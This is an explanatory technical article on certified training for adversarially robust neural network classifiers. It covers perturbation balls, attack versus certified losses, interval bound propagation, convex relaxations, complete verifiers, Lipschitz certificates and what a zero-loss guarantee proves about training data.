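# Zero-loss guarantees in robust neural network training: what they prove on training data and what they leave open

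## What does it mean to guarantee a network's predictions on its training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, it returns one of the ten digits. A neural network classifier takes the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), passes them through layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs one score per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest score. The multipliers inside the layers are the network's parameters, which are adjusted during training.

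The network assigns each class $j$ a score $f_j(x)$ on input $x$. The margin of the correct class $y$ over a competing class $j$ is $f_y(x) - f_j(x)$. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the prediction is correct when all nine are positive, so it is enough to check that the smallest is positive.

Training starts from a training set, a finite collection of inputs that people have labeled with their correct classes. A loss function takes the network's scores for an input and the input's label, and returns a nonnegative number that gets smaller as the network does better. The hinge loss, which is convenient to reason with, equals $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the smallest margin, so it is zero once the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in practice, can approach zero but never reaches it. The training algorithm averages the loss over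 the training set and changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average. People then use the network on unseen inputs, and researchers estimate how well it will do on them by testing it on a test set kept out of training.

Checking that a trained network gets its training examples right requires no theory, because we can run it on each one. The difficulty is checking the inputs very close to those examples, because there are far too many to run.

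### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that someone can switch a network's prediction on a test image almost at will by computing a change to the image too small for people to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The same altered image often caused other networks to make mistakes, including networks trained on different data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the phenomenon back through work on spam filters in 2004 to a theoretical paper from 1988.

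A network can assign different classes to a training example and a point very close to it. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained an ordinary network on points scattered over a plane and plotted the class boundaries. Some training points had neighbours, less than 0.08 away in each coordinate, that the network put in the other class.

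Saying what a network should withstand requires a fixed set of allowed changes to its input. The perturbation ball of radius ε around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of $x$, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box, and every pixel of an image can change by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. Its ball is round, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The two norms can give very different distances for the same change to an image. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and shifting every one of them by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm but $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ in the ℓ2 norm. A claim of robustness "at ε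 = 0.1" therefore needs to specify the norm.

Neither ball captures what people mean by "looks the same". Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, call bounded ℓ∞ change a common proxy for it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, note that ε must be small enough that the true class does not change inside the ball. Otherwise, a network that gave the same prediction throughout the ball would be wrong somewhere in it.

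### Attack loss, worst-case loss, certified loss

The worst-case loss at an example is the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(x,y) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y).$$

With the hinge loss, a worst-case loss of zero means that the correct class leads by at least 1 at every point of the ball. The worst-case loss is hard to compute because the loss can have many separate peaks over the ball, and finding the highest is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network, and training would need the answer for every example many times. Training methods therefore replace the worst-case loss with a quantity that is practical to compute.

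An attack searches the ball for a point with high loss instead of computing the maximum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball. It computes which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside, and repeats. The loss at the point it finds is the attack loss, which cannot exceed the maximum because the point is in the ball.

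Certified training replaces the maximum with a bound. A verification algorithm computes, for each competing class, a number that the margin provably never falls below anywhere in the ball. Feeding those numbers into the loss in place of the real margins gives the certified loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, spells out what the loss function must satisfy for this to work: it depends only on differences between scores, and it goes up when a competitor's score goes up. (For the hinge loss, "never goes down" is the accurate version, and it suffices.) Every real margin is at least as large as its bound, so the loss at every real input is at most the certified loss. The bounds tend to be pessimistic, partly because the nine smallest margins may occur at nine different inputs, but pessimism only pushes the certified loss up. Hence

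$$\text{attack loss} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{certified loss}.$$

A zero certified loss guarantees more than a zero attack loss, as two cases with invented numbers show. Suppose the smallest margin over the ball around a training example is −0.4, so some allowed change fools the network, but the attack finds no margin below 1.2. The attack loss is $\max(0, 1-1.2) = 0$, while the worst-case loss is 1.4. A zero attack loss therefore does not rule out an adversarial example in the ball. For another training example, suppose a verifier proves that no margin in the ball falls below 1.1. The certified loss is then zero, and since the worst-case loss cannot exceed it or be negative, the worst-case loss is also zero, and no stronger attack can change that.

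Testing with a weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with an attack that estimates slopes by comparing pairs of nearby inputs instead of computing gradients. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), fell from 75% under the weaker evaluation to below 10%. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to 0%. The defences had only made adversarial inputs hard for the original attacks to find.

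Raghunathan and colleagues give a reason to expect this when training uses an attack. If the attack performs badly on a network, the attack loss is low even if the network isn't robust, so minimising that loss can lead training to such a network. Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead moves training away from networks where the bound is loose, because a loose bound is high.

A positive certified loss is inconclusive, because the example may be vulnerable or the bounds may just be loose. A certificate is a proof that the predicted class is constant over the perturbation ball of one input, and the certified error is the share of examples in a stated set that lack a certificate for the correct class. Wong and Kolter's network for MNIST got 4.11% of test images wrong under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and its certified error was 5.82%. The true worst-case error lies somewhere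 between the two. For a conventionally trained network, the corresponding figures were 81.68% and 100%.

Many recent methods combine attack-based and certified training because this gives a better balance between certified robustness and ordinary accuracy. Whether a loss of zero still guarantees robustness on the training data depends on how the two are combined. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of attack loss and certified loss. Neither term can be negative, so if the certified loss has any weight, it must be zero when the sum is zero. CC-IBP mixes the margins before applying the loss function, so its loss can be zero without a certificate. With the hinge loss, for example, an equal mix of an attack margin of 3 and a proven bound of −1 gives a margin of 1 and a loss of zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interpolation between the bounds as unsound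 but favourable.

### The conditional form

A zero-loss guarantee is a conditional theorem. Its simplest version is that if the robust loss, averaged over the training set, is exactly zero, then for every training example $(x_i, y_i)$, the network predicts $y_i$ on every input $x'$ in the example's perturbation ball.

When the robust loss is a certified loss and its average over the training set is exactly zero, the certified loss is zero at every training example, because none of the losses can be negative. The worst-case loss is never larger than the certified loss, so it is also zero at each example. If the loss function is zero only when all margins are positive, every prediction in the ball around each training example is correct. A small but nonzero average doesn't guarantee this, because the loss could still be large at a few examples.

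The guarantee assumes that training reaches zero loss, which the theorem does not ensure. Wong and Kolter state the condition in parentheses, writing that the resulting network has the guarantee "(if we achieve low loss)". In their two-dimensional example, robust training brought the certified error to zero, so every training point had a certificate at radius 0.08. Whether the same is possible with real images is an empirical question.

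A zero-loss guarantee can bound how the loss decays within the network, rather than establish constant predictions over a ball. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) studies neural ordinary differential equations, whose internal state evolves continuously in time before an output layer converts it into scores. Its Lyapunov loss measures how far this evolution violates a condition that would force it towards the correct answer. If some choice of parameters attains a Lyapunov loss of exactly zero, then for each training pair the ordinary loss at internal time $t$ is at most its starting value times $e^{-\kappa t}$, where κ > 0 is a rate fixed in advance. This bound applies to unperturbed examples, and extending it to perturbed inputs takes a further theorem. The paper leaves to future work what happens when the Lyapunov loss is only approximately minimised and what follows for data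 outside the training set.

In its plain form, the guarantee covers only the training examples and the balls around them, in one norm and at one radius. If ε was 0.1, it doesn't cover a perturbation of size 0.11, a rotated image that falls outside the ball, or a new photograph far from all the training examples. One can still run the verifier on the new photograph, but without a label, a certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same for nearby inputs, and that prediction may be wrong.

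### From adversarial training to the first certificates

Szegedy and colleagues had already considered training on adversarial examples, but the search for them was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it affordable with a one-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the practice its standard formulation, a minimum over the parameters θ of an expected maximum over perturbations δ:

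$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is training. They also stated an early form of the conditional, that if the expected worst-case loss (nearly) vanishes, the model is perfectly robust to the specified attacks. That expectation is over the whole data distribution, but a training run has only a finite sample, and a guarantee on training data is the counterpart for that sample.

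Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem with PGD. To test how well PGD does this, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. These results are good evidence of robustness but not proof, and the same is true of later tests by Uesato and colleagues, which found no sizeable drop in accuracy for the CIFAR-10 defence.

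The first trainable certificates for networks soon followed, in two concurrent papers published in 2018. Raghunathan and colleagues handled networks with one hidden layer. They trained an MNIST network with 4.2% error on clean test images and proved that no ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. Wong and Kolter enclosed every output that a perturbation could produce in a simpler convex set. Their method worked on deeper networks and certified a much lower error of 5.82%. Both bounds come from certifying test images with known labels, and neither depends on zero training loss.

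### Other meanings of "robust training"

The phrase "robust training" has two further uses in the literature. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses it for learning when some of the labels are wrong. This is common, and the paper cites reported error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets. It explicitly leaves adversarial inputs to a different field. NIST lists "robust training" among the defences against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The methods include letting several models vote and trimming the loss.

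Zero-loss guarantees address neither problem. They take the training set and its labels as given and protect only against changes to the input. Song and colleagues cite work showing that deep networks can fit a training set with any proportion of corrupted labels, so a low loss is not evidence that the labels are right. If a picture of a 7 is labeled 1 and the certified loss on that picture reaches zero, the network provably classifies the picture and every allowed variation of it as a 1.

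## How does certified training turn a loss into a proof?

In certified training, a bounding algorithm computes lower bounds on the margins, and these bounds provide the proof. If all of them are positive at a training example, that example is certified. The loss function then only combines the bounds into one number. Because the bounds depend on the network's parameters through ordinary arithmetic, the training algorithm can work out how each parameter affects them and adjust the parameters to raise the bounds.

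### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest bounding algorithm in wide use. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues turned it into a competitive training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). IBP stores a lower and an upper limit for every input and activation in the network. At the input, pixel $i$ lies between $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$, and these intervals together form exactly the ℓ∞ ball. The algorithm then computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before.

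Most layers first multiply the incoming vector by a weight matrix $W$ and add a vector $b$, then apply a nonlinear function to each entry. This function is most often ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For the first operation it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ, halfway between the limits, and its radius $r$, half the distance between them. The new centre and radius are

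$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with all minus signs removed. The centre moves exactly as a single input would. The radius formula describes the worst case, in which every incoming number sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest in one direction. The signs of the weights then stop mattering and their sizes add up. ReLU is easier, because it never decreases: applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits.

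At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues bound each margin directly instead of bounding the two scores and subtracting. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the margin between them is also a weighted sum, whose weights come from subtracting one score's weights from the other's. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### A network with two hidden units

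Suppose a two-class network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden units $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and margin $2h_1 - h_2$. At the training example $(1, 0)$, both hidden units equal 1, so the margin is 1 and the prediction is correct.

With ε = 0.1, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have centres 1 and 0, each with radius 0.1. The sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both have centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU doesn't change these bounds because they are positive. The margin has centre 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and radius 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, so IBP gives a lower bound of 0.4. Because this bound is positive, the example has a certificate. With two classes, cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, and substituting the bound gives a certified loss of $\ln(1 + e^{-0.4}) = 0.513$.

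Both units are active throughout the ball, so the margin is $2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$, and its true minimum is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. IBP gives a lower value because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently. It combines the lowest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.9$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 1.1$, and no single input has both values of $x_1$.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
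|---|---|---|
| Range of $h_1$ and of $h_2$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| IBP lower bound on the margin | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| True minimum margin | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Certified loss (cross-entropy) | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| Worst-case loss (cross-entropy) | 0.437 | 0.598 |

At ε = 0.2, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly with a margin of at least 0.2, but IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.2, so IBP cannot certify the example. The IBP bound here is 1 − 6ε and the true minimum is 1 − 4ε, so IBP certifies only radii below 1/6, although the network is robust at any radius below 1/4.

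The same network shows why it helps to fold the subtraction into the last layer. Suppose the two scores were $3h_1$ and $h_1 + h_2$, which have the same difference as before. At ε = 0.1, the first score is at least 2.4 and the second is at most 2.4. Subtracting these bounds gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin, which is too weak for a certificate, but bounding the difference directly still gives 0.4.

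### Wong and Kolter's convex bound

Wong and Kolter keep some of the connections between units that IBP drops. They start from the set of reachable outputs, meaning every vector of scores that some allowed perturbation can produce:

$$\mathcal{Z}_\varepsilon(x) = \{ f(x + \Delta) : \|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \}.$$

If the correct class has the highest score in every output the network can produce from inputs in the ball, the ball contains no adversarial example. The set of these outputs is not convex, and searching it exactly is hard, so Wong and Kolter search a larger convex set that contains it. The correct class's smallest margin over the other classes in the larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so a positive value proves that the ball contains no adversarial example.

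To build the larger set, they relax each ReLU. Suppose that bounds on the earlier layers place a ReLU's input $\hat z$ between $\ell$ and $u$. If both limits are positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and need no relaxation. If the interval straddles zero, the unit is unstable, and Wong and Kolter let its output $z$ be any number that satisfies

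$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

On a plot of output against input, these conditions form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. With $\ell = -1$ and $u = 3$, for example, they allow any output from 0 to 0.75 for an input of 0, while a real ReLU outputs 0. IBP allows any output from 0 to 3, whatever the input.

Every constraint is now linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Solving one for every training example and competing class, at every training step, would still take far too long. Wong and Kolter avoid this with duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any solution that satisfies its constraints, optimal or not, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They therefore need only a reasonable guess at the dual solution.

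They show that such a guess takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The pass starts from the weights that define the margin and multiplies them by each layer's weights in reverse order. At a ReLU that is always active, the number passes unchanged. At one that is always off, it becomes zero, and at an unstable one it shrinks by the factor $u/(u-\ell)$. If $a$ is the vector that arrives at the input, the bound has the form

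$$J_\varepsilon = a^\top x + \beta - \varepsilon \|a\|_1 - s,$$

where β collects the contributions of the layers' constant terms $b$, and $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$. The term $s$, which is never negative, is the price of the triangles: it adds up the slack at those unstable units whose rise would lower the margin. With no unstable units, $s$ is zero and the bound is exact.

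This happens in the two-unit network at ε = 0.2, where the inputs to both ReLUs lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so both units are always active. The backward pass turns the margin weights (2, −1) into $a = (2 - 1,\; 2 + 1) = (1, 3)$. The bound is then 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, which is the true minimum. Because it is positive, it certifies the example that IBP could not.

The same procedure computes the limits $\ell$ and $u$ for the hidden layers by treating each layer in turn as the output. This step takes most of the computation because it needs a separate pass for every input dimension and every unstable unit.

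Two results connect the bound to training. Theorem 2 collects the bounds for all competing classes in a vector $J_\varepsilon(x)$ and states that

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\Delta), y) \;\le\; L(-J_\varepsilon(x), y)$$

for any loss that depends only on differences between scores and never falls when a competitor's score rises. The minus sign appears because the loss takes the competitors' scores relative to the correct class, which are the margins with their signs reversed. The right-hand side is a certified loss, and training minimises its sum over the training set.

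Corollary 1 certifies that no input within ε of $x$ receives a different class if every entry of $J_\varepsilon(x)$ for a competing class is positive. The printed condition is "≥ 0", with a remark that all elements must be greater than zero. The stricter condition is the right one because the proof establishes only that the correct score is at least as high as the others, so a bound of exactly zero allows a tie. The corollary does not involve the loss and holds for any ReLU network, however it was trained. The loss matters because a low enough value guarantees that all these entries are positive. For cross-entropy, any value below ln 2, about 0.693, is low enough.

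### What the bound achieved in practice

In Wong and Kolter's two-dimensional experiment, the training set was 12 random points in a square with random labels. They placed the points at least 0.16 apart in the ℓ∞ norm so that balls of radius 0.08 around them would not overlap. Overlapping balls with different labels would make the task impossible, because the network would have to give two predictions for the same input. A network with four hidden layers of 100 units reached zero certified error. This shows that the method can satisfy at least the essential part of the condition for a zero-loss guarantee when a solution certainly exists and the network is very large for the data. Wong and Kolter note that the experiment has no notion of generalisation, since the labels are random.

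The MNIST network was convolutional, meaning its first layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. After 100 passes through the training set, its error was 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under attack, and its certified error was 5.82%. The same network had an error of 1.07% on clean images after ordinary training. Some runs got stuck unless ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first half of training. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter estimated to be 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

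The gap between attack and certificate was narrower still on a dataset of human activity recorded by sensors, where at ε = 0.05 the attack caused 21.52% error and the certified error was 21.90%. Robust training reduced accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where the error on clean images rose from 9.36% to 21.73% and the certified error was 34.53%. On both datasets the certified error was close to the error an attack could cause, so most of the remaining error came from the network and not from loose bounds.

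### Why the looser bound often trains better

Wong and Kolter also considered interval bounds but concluded that they were of no particular use for robust classification. For one random network with two outputs, the reachable values of the first output ran from 1.81 to 1.85. Their convex bound followed this range closely, but layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range about 600 times as wide.

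They were right about random networks, where intervals widen quickly with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most layers of weights multiply the radius by between 10 and 100, and that ReLU shrinks it only a little in networks not trained with interval bounds. But training can change the network so that the bound is tighter. The margin of the two-unit network near $(1, 0)$ is $x_1 + 3x_2$, and a network with the single hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2)$ as its margin has the same values there. IBP bounds this second network exactly, at 1 − 4ε. At ε = 0.2 only the second network has a positive IBP bound, so minimising the certified loss favours it.

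Gowal and colleagues showed that this happens at scale. IBP training reached a certified error of 2.23% on MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier single network. They had to introduce the constraint gradually, raising ε slowly from 0. Ordinary cross-entropy had all the weight in their loss at the start of training and half at the end.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for why IBP can outperform methods with tighter bounds, even though it takes less compute. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 while raising ε to 8/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each could change by up to 8). Early on, when ε was small, Wong and Kolter's method had a loss of 0.85 and IBP 1.64, as expected given that IBP's bounds are looser. By the end IBP was slightly ahead,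 with a test error of 73.19% against 73.91%. The loss under the tighter method varied sharply along the direction of each training step, which makes the steps unreliable. The lines that bound each ReLU in a tight relaxation have slopes that shift as the parameters change, while IBP in effect uses flat lines. The gap of 0.72 percentage points would be weak evidence for this explanation on its own, but they also built a method with tight bounds and a smoother loss, and its error was lower than both, at 70.92%. At the smaller radius of 2/255, the tighter method still tends to do better than IBP.

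### Losses that no longer bound the worst case

IBP training produces tight bounds but lowers ordinary accuracy, because keeping every interval narrow makes the network lose useful features. Müller and colleagues measured this conflict on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 by comparing the direction in which each loss would change the parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the IBP loss scored 0.56 against ordinary cross-entropy, while their own method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), scored 0.81.

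SABR applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation ball. It first runs a PGD attack to find a point with high loss. It then places a box around that point, with a radius that is a fraction λ of ε, and shifts the box if necessary to fit inside the full ball. The loss is cross-entropy computed from the IBP bounds over the small box.

In the two-unit network at ε = 0.2, the attack would find the worst point, $(0.8, -0.2)$. With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.02 and, after the shift, is centred at $(0.82, -0.18)$. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.16 on the margin over this box, which corresponds to a loss of 0.616. The true worst-case loss is 0.598, and IBP on the full ball gives 0.798. SABR's loss is much closer to the true value because the interval errors shrink with the box.

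How close the approximation is depends on whether the attack found the right part of the ball. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the result is generally not a sound bound for the full ball. A box with λ = 0.1 covers a hundredth of the ball's area in two dimensions, and a fraction of $10^{-784}$ of its volume with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Attacks can miss errors even with many steps and restarts. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that changed the network's prediction for an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two. If such a point lies outside the small box, SABR's hinge loss can be zero even though the network is wrong inside the ball.

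In some settings, SABR also multiplies the interval limits by 0.8 before each ReLU. The shrunken intervals may no longer be valid bounds, even for the small box.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that what matters is having one adjustable parameter that moves the loss from the attack loss to the certified loss. SABR has this property, with λ as the parameter. They obtained similar results from simpler mixtures, among them MTL-IBP:

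$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{certified}}.$$

Like SABR's loss, the MTL-IBP loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but unlike SABR's, it would still prove robustness if it were exactly zero and α were positive. A small positive value may not, because $L_{\text{MTL}}$ guarantees only that the certified loss is at most $L_{\text{MTL}}/\alpha$. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, so a mixed loss of 0.01 at a training example shows only that its certified loss is at most 2.5, which is compatible with a negative margin. These methods use cross-entropy, which is never exactly zero, so the mixed loss at that example would have to fall below about 0.0028 to prove robustness.

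The same arithmetic applies to the more recent method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which keeps the IBP term but replaces the attack term with a measure of how much the network's predictions under attack differ from those of a second, already robust network. Exp-IBP, another of De Palma and colleagues' mixtures, multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them, so a small enough attack loss can make the product tiny even when the certified loss is large.

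The mixtures work as training objectives, but their values are poor measures of robustness. De Palma and colleagues compared them with the true worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using a fairly tight but computationally demanding bound in place of the true value. The best-performing networks were not always those whose training loss was closest to this bound. At ε = 2/255, the best trade-off came from losses above the bound, and at 8/255 from losses below it.

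### Complete and incomplete verifiers

After a network is trained on a mixture, a verifier checks one example at a time to produce its certificates. Separating training from verification doesn't make the certificates less rigorous, because they depend only on the finished network.

Wong and Kolter's bound and IBP are incomplete verifiers. A positive bound proves that the prediction is correct throughout the ball, but any other value is inconclusive. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the prediction is correct throughout the ball or finds an adversarial example.

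Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until a quickly computed bound can decide each one. For example, suppose the input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the margin is $0.6 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x + 0.5)$. The margin's true minimum is 0.1, at $x = 0$.

- IBP gives 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9, so it cannot decide.
- The triangle relaxation, solved exactly, gives −0.15, which is much closer but still undecided.
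- The verifier then splits on the second ReLU. If $x$ is below −0.5, that unit outputs zero and the margin is at least 0.6. If $x$ is −0.5 or more, the unit outputs exactly $x + 0.5$, and the relaxation now gives 0.1. Both cases are positive, so the prediction is provably correct over the whole interval.

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so twenty of them could produce about a million. Training therefore makes complete verification feasible mainly by leaving few unstable units. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of units were unstable in a network trained on PGD attacks alone, compared with 3.67% after SABR training and 1.18% after IBP training.

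In practice, every verifier has a time limit. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per image. Gowal and colleagues gave a commercial solver 10 minutes, tried a linear relaxation if that failed, and counted the image as vulnerable if both failed. A time limit can therefore make a published certified error too high, but not too low.

The choice of verifier can decide whether a network appears robust. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 63.24% on test images under branch and bound. Linear relaxations, which take less computation, certified 51.35%, and IBP certified 0.00%. The training objective included the IBP loss, but with a weight of 0.004 it only made the network easier for better verifiers to certify. At ε = 8/255, where the weight was 0.5, IBP certified 34.64% and branch and bound 35.44%. Müller and colleagues saw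 the same pattern as they shrank SABR's box. The share of images certified by IBP fell quickly, while the share certified by their complete verifier rose at first because the less constrained networks were more accurate.

A zero-loss guarantee therefore requires the loss and the verifier to match. A low IBP loss can serve as a proof by itself, because the bounds used to compute it also provide the certificate. For the mixtures, finding the number of certified training examples requires running the verifier on them.

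### Lipschitz certificates

The second main route to a certificate bounds how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. If a margin equals $m$ at the training example and has Lipschitz constant $K$, it stays positive at every distance below

$$\frac{m}{K}.$$

This is a certified radius, and once $K$ is known it takes a single run of the network to compute.

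The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on $K$, the constant of the whole network. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. In *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, Lee, Lee and Park estimate each stretch factor by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true factor from below, so stopping before it converges can make the certified radius too large. If $K$ applies to the vector of all scores rather than to one margin, the certified radius becomes $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$, because the correct score can fall while a competitor's rises.

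In the two-unit network, the first layer stretches vectors by at most √2 and the margin weights (2, −1) by at most √5. The product is √10, about 3.16, so the margin of 1 at $(1, 0)$ gives a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.316. This also covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 that IBP failed to certify, because the corners of that square are 0.2 × √2 = 0.283 from its centre. Converting an ℓ∞ radius to the ℓ2 radius that covers it multiplies it by √2 in two dimensions, but by √784 = 28 for an MNIST image. Lipschitz certificates are therefore used mostly for ℓ2 perturbations.

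Training can use the Lipschitz bound just as it uses IBP. It subtracts from each margin the largest drop that the Lipschitz constant allows within distance ε, then computes the loss from the reduced margins. The result is a certified loss, so with a loss such as the hinge loss, a value of zero still implies robustness.

A global constant gives a loose bound because it has to hold for every possible input, including those far from any training example. At the point $(0, 1)$, the two-unit network has a margin of 2 and the second unit is off. The nearest input with a margin of zero is 0.707 away, but the global constant certifies a radius of only 2/3.16 = 0.632. In deep networks this looseness multiplies from layer to layer. Lee, Lee and Park note that training against a global constant limits what the network can express, which reduces accuracy. Constants for the neighbourhood of each example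 would be tighter but would take too much computation to use during training.

Their remedy combines the two approaches by computing a ball and a box at every layer. The ball's radius comes from the Lipschitz constants, and the box's sides come from interval arithmetic and the previous layer's ball. All reachable values lie inside both shapes, so the final bound only needs to consider their overlap. In their measurements, the combination tightened the bounds by 25% to 55% on average compared with the ball alone. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it performed about as well as IBP.

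*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) computes a certified radius from a linear lower bound on the margin that is valid inside the ball of radius ε around the example. A relaxation like Wong and Kolter's provides such a bound. Dividing the bound's value at the example by the size of its slope gives a distance within which the bound stays positive, and the certified radius is the smaller of that distance and ε. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the size of the slope is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

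This can still prove robustness over a smaller ball when the certificate for the full ball fails. For the two-unit network at ε = 0.3, the linear bound around $(1, 0)$ is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Its minimum over the ball is −0.2, so Corollary 1 does not apply. But the bound equals 1 at $(1, 0)$ and its slope has size 1 + 3 = 4, so it stays positive at every distance below 1/4 = 0.25. The network therefore provably predicts correctly at those distances, and its actual robustness extends no further.

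## Why can cross-entropy never reach zero, and how low is low enough?

Cross-entropy is positive for every finite set of scores, so a theorem that assumes a cross-entropy of exactly zero never applies to a real network. But a certified loss below ln 2 is enough to certify that an example is robust.

### Cross-entropy in terms of margins

Cross-entropy first turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability:

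$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{f_y}$ turns the top into 1. In the denominator, the correct class now contributes 1, and each competing class $j$ contributes $e^{f_j - f_y}$. This is $e^{-m_j}$, where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$. Hence

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) use this form in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* to analyse a family of losses that replace the logarithm with other increasing functions of the same sum.

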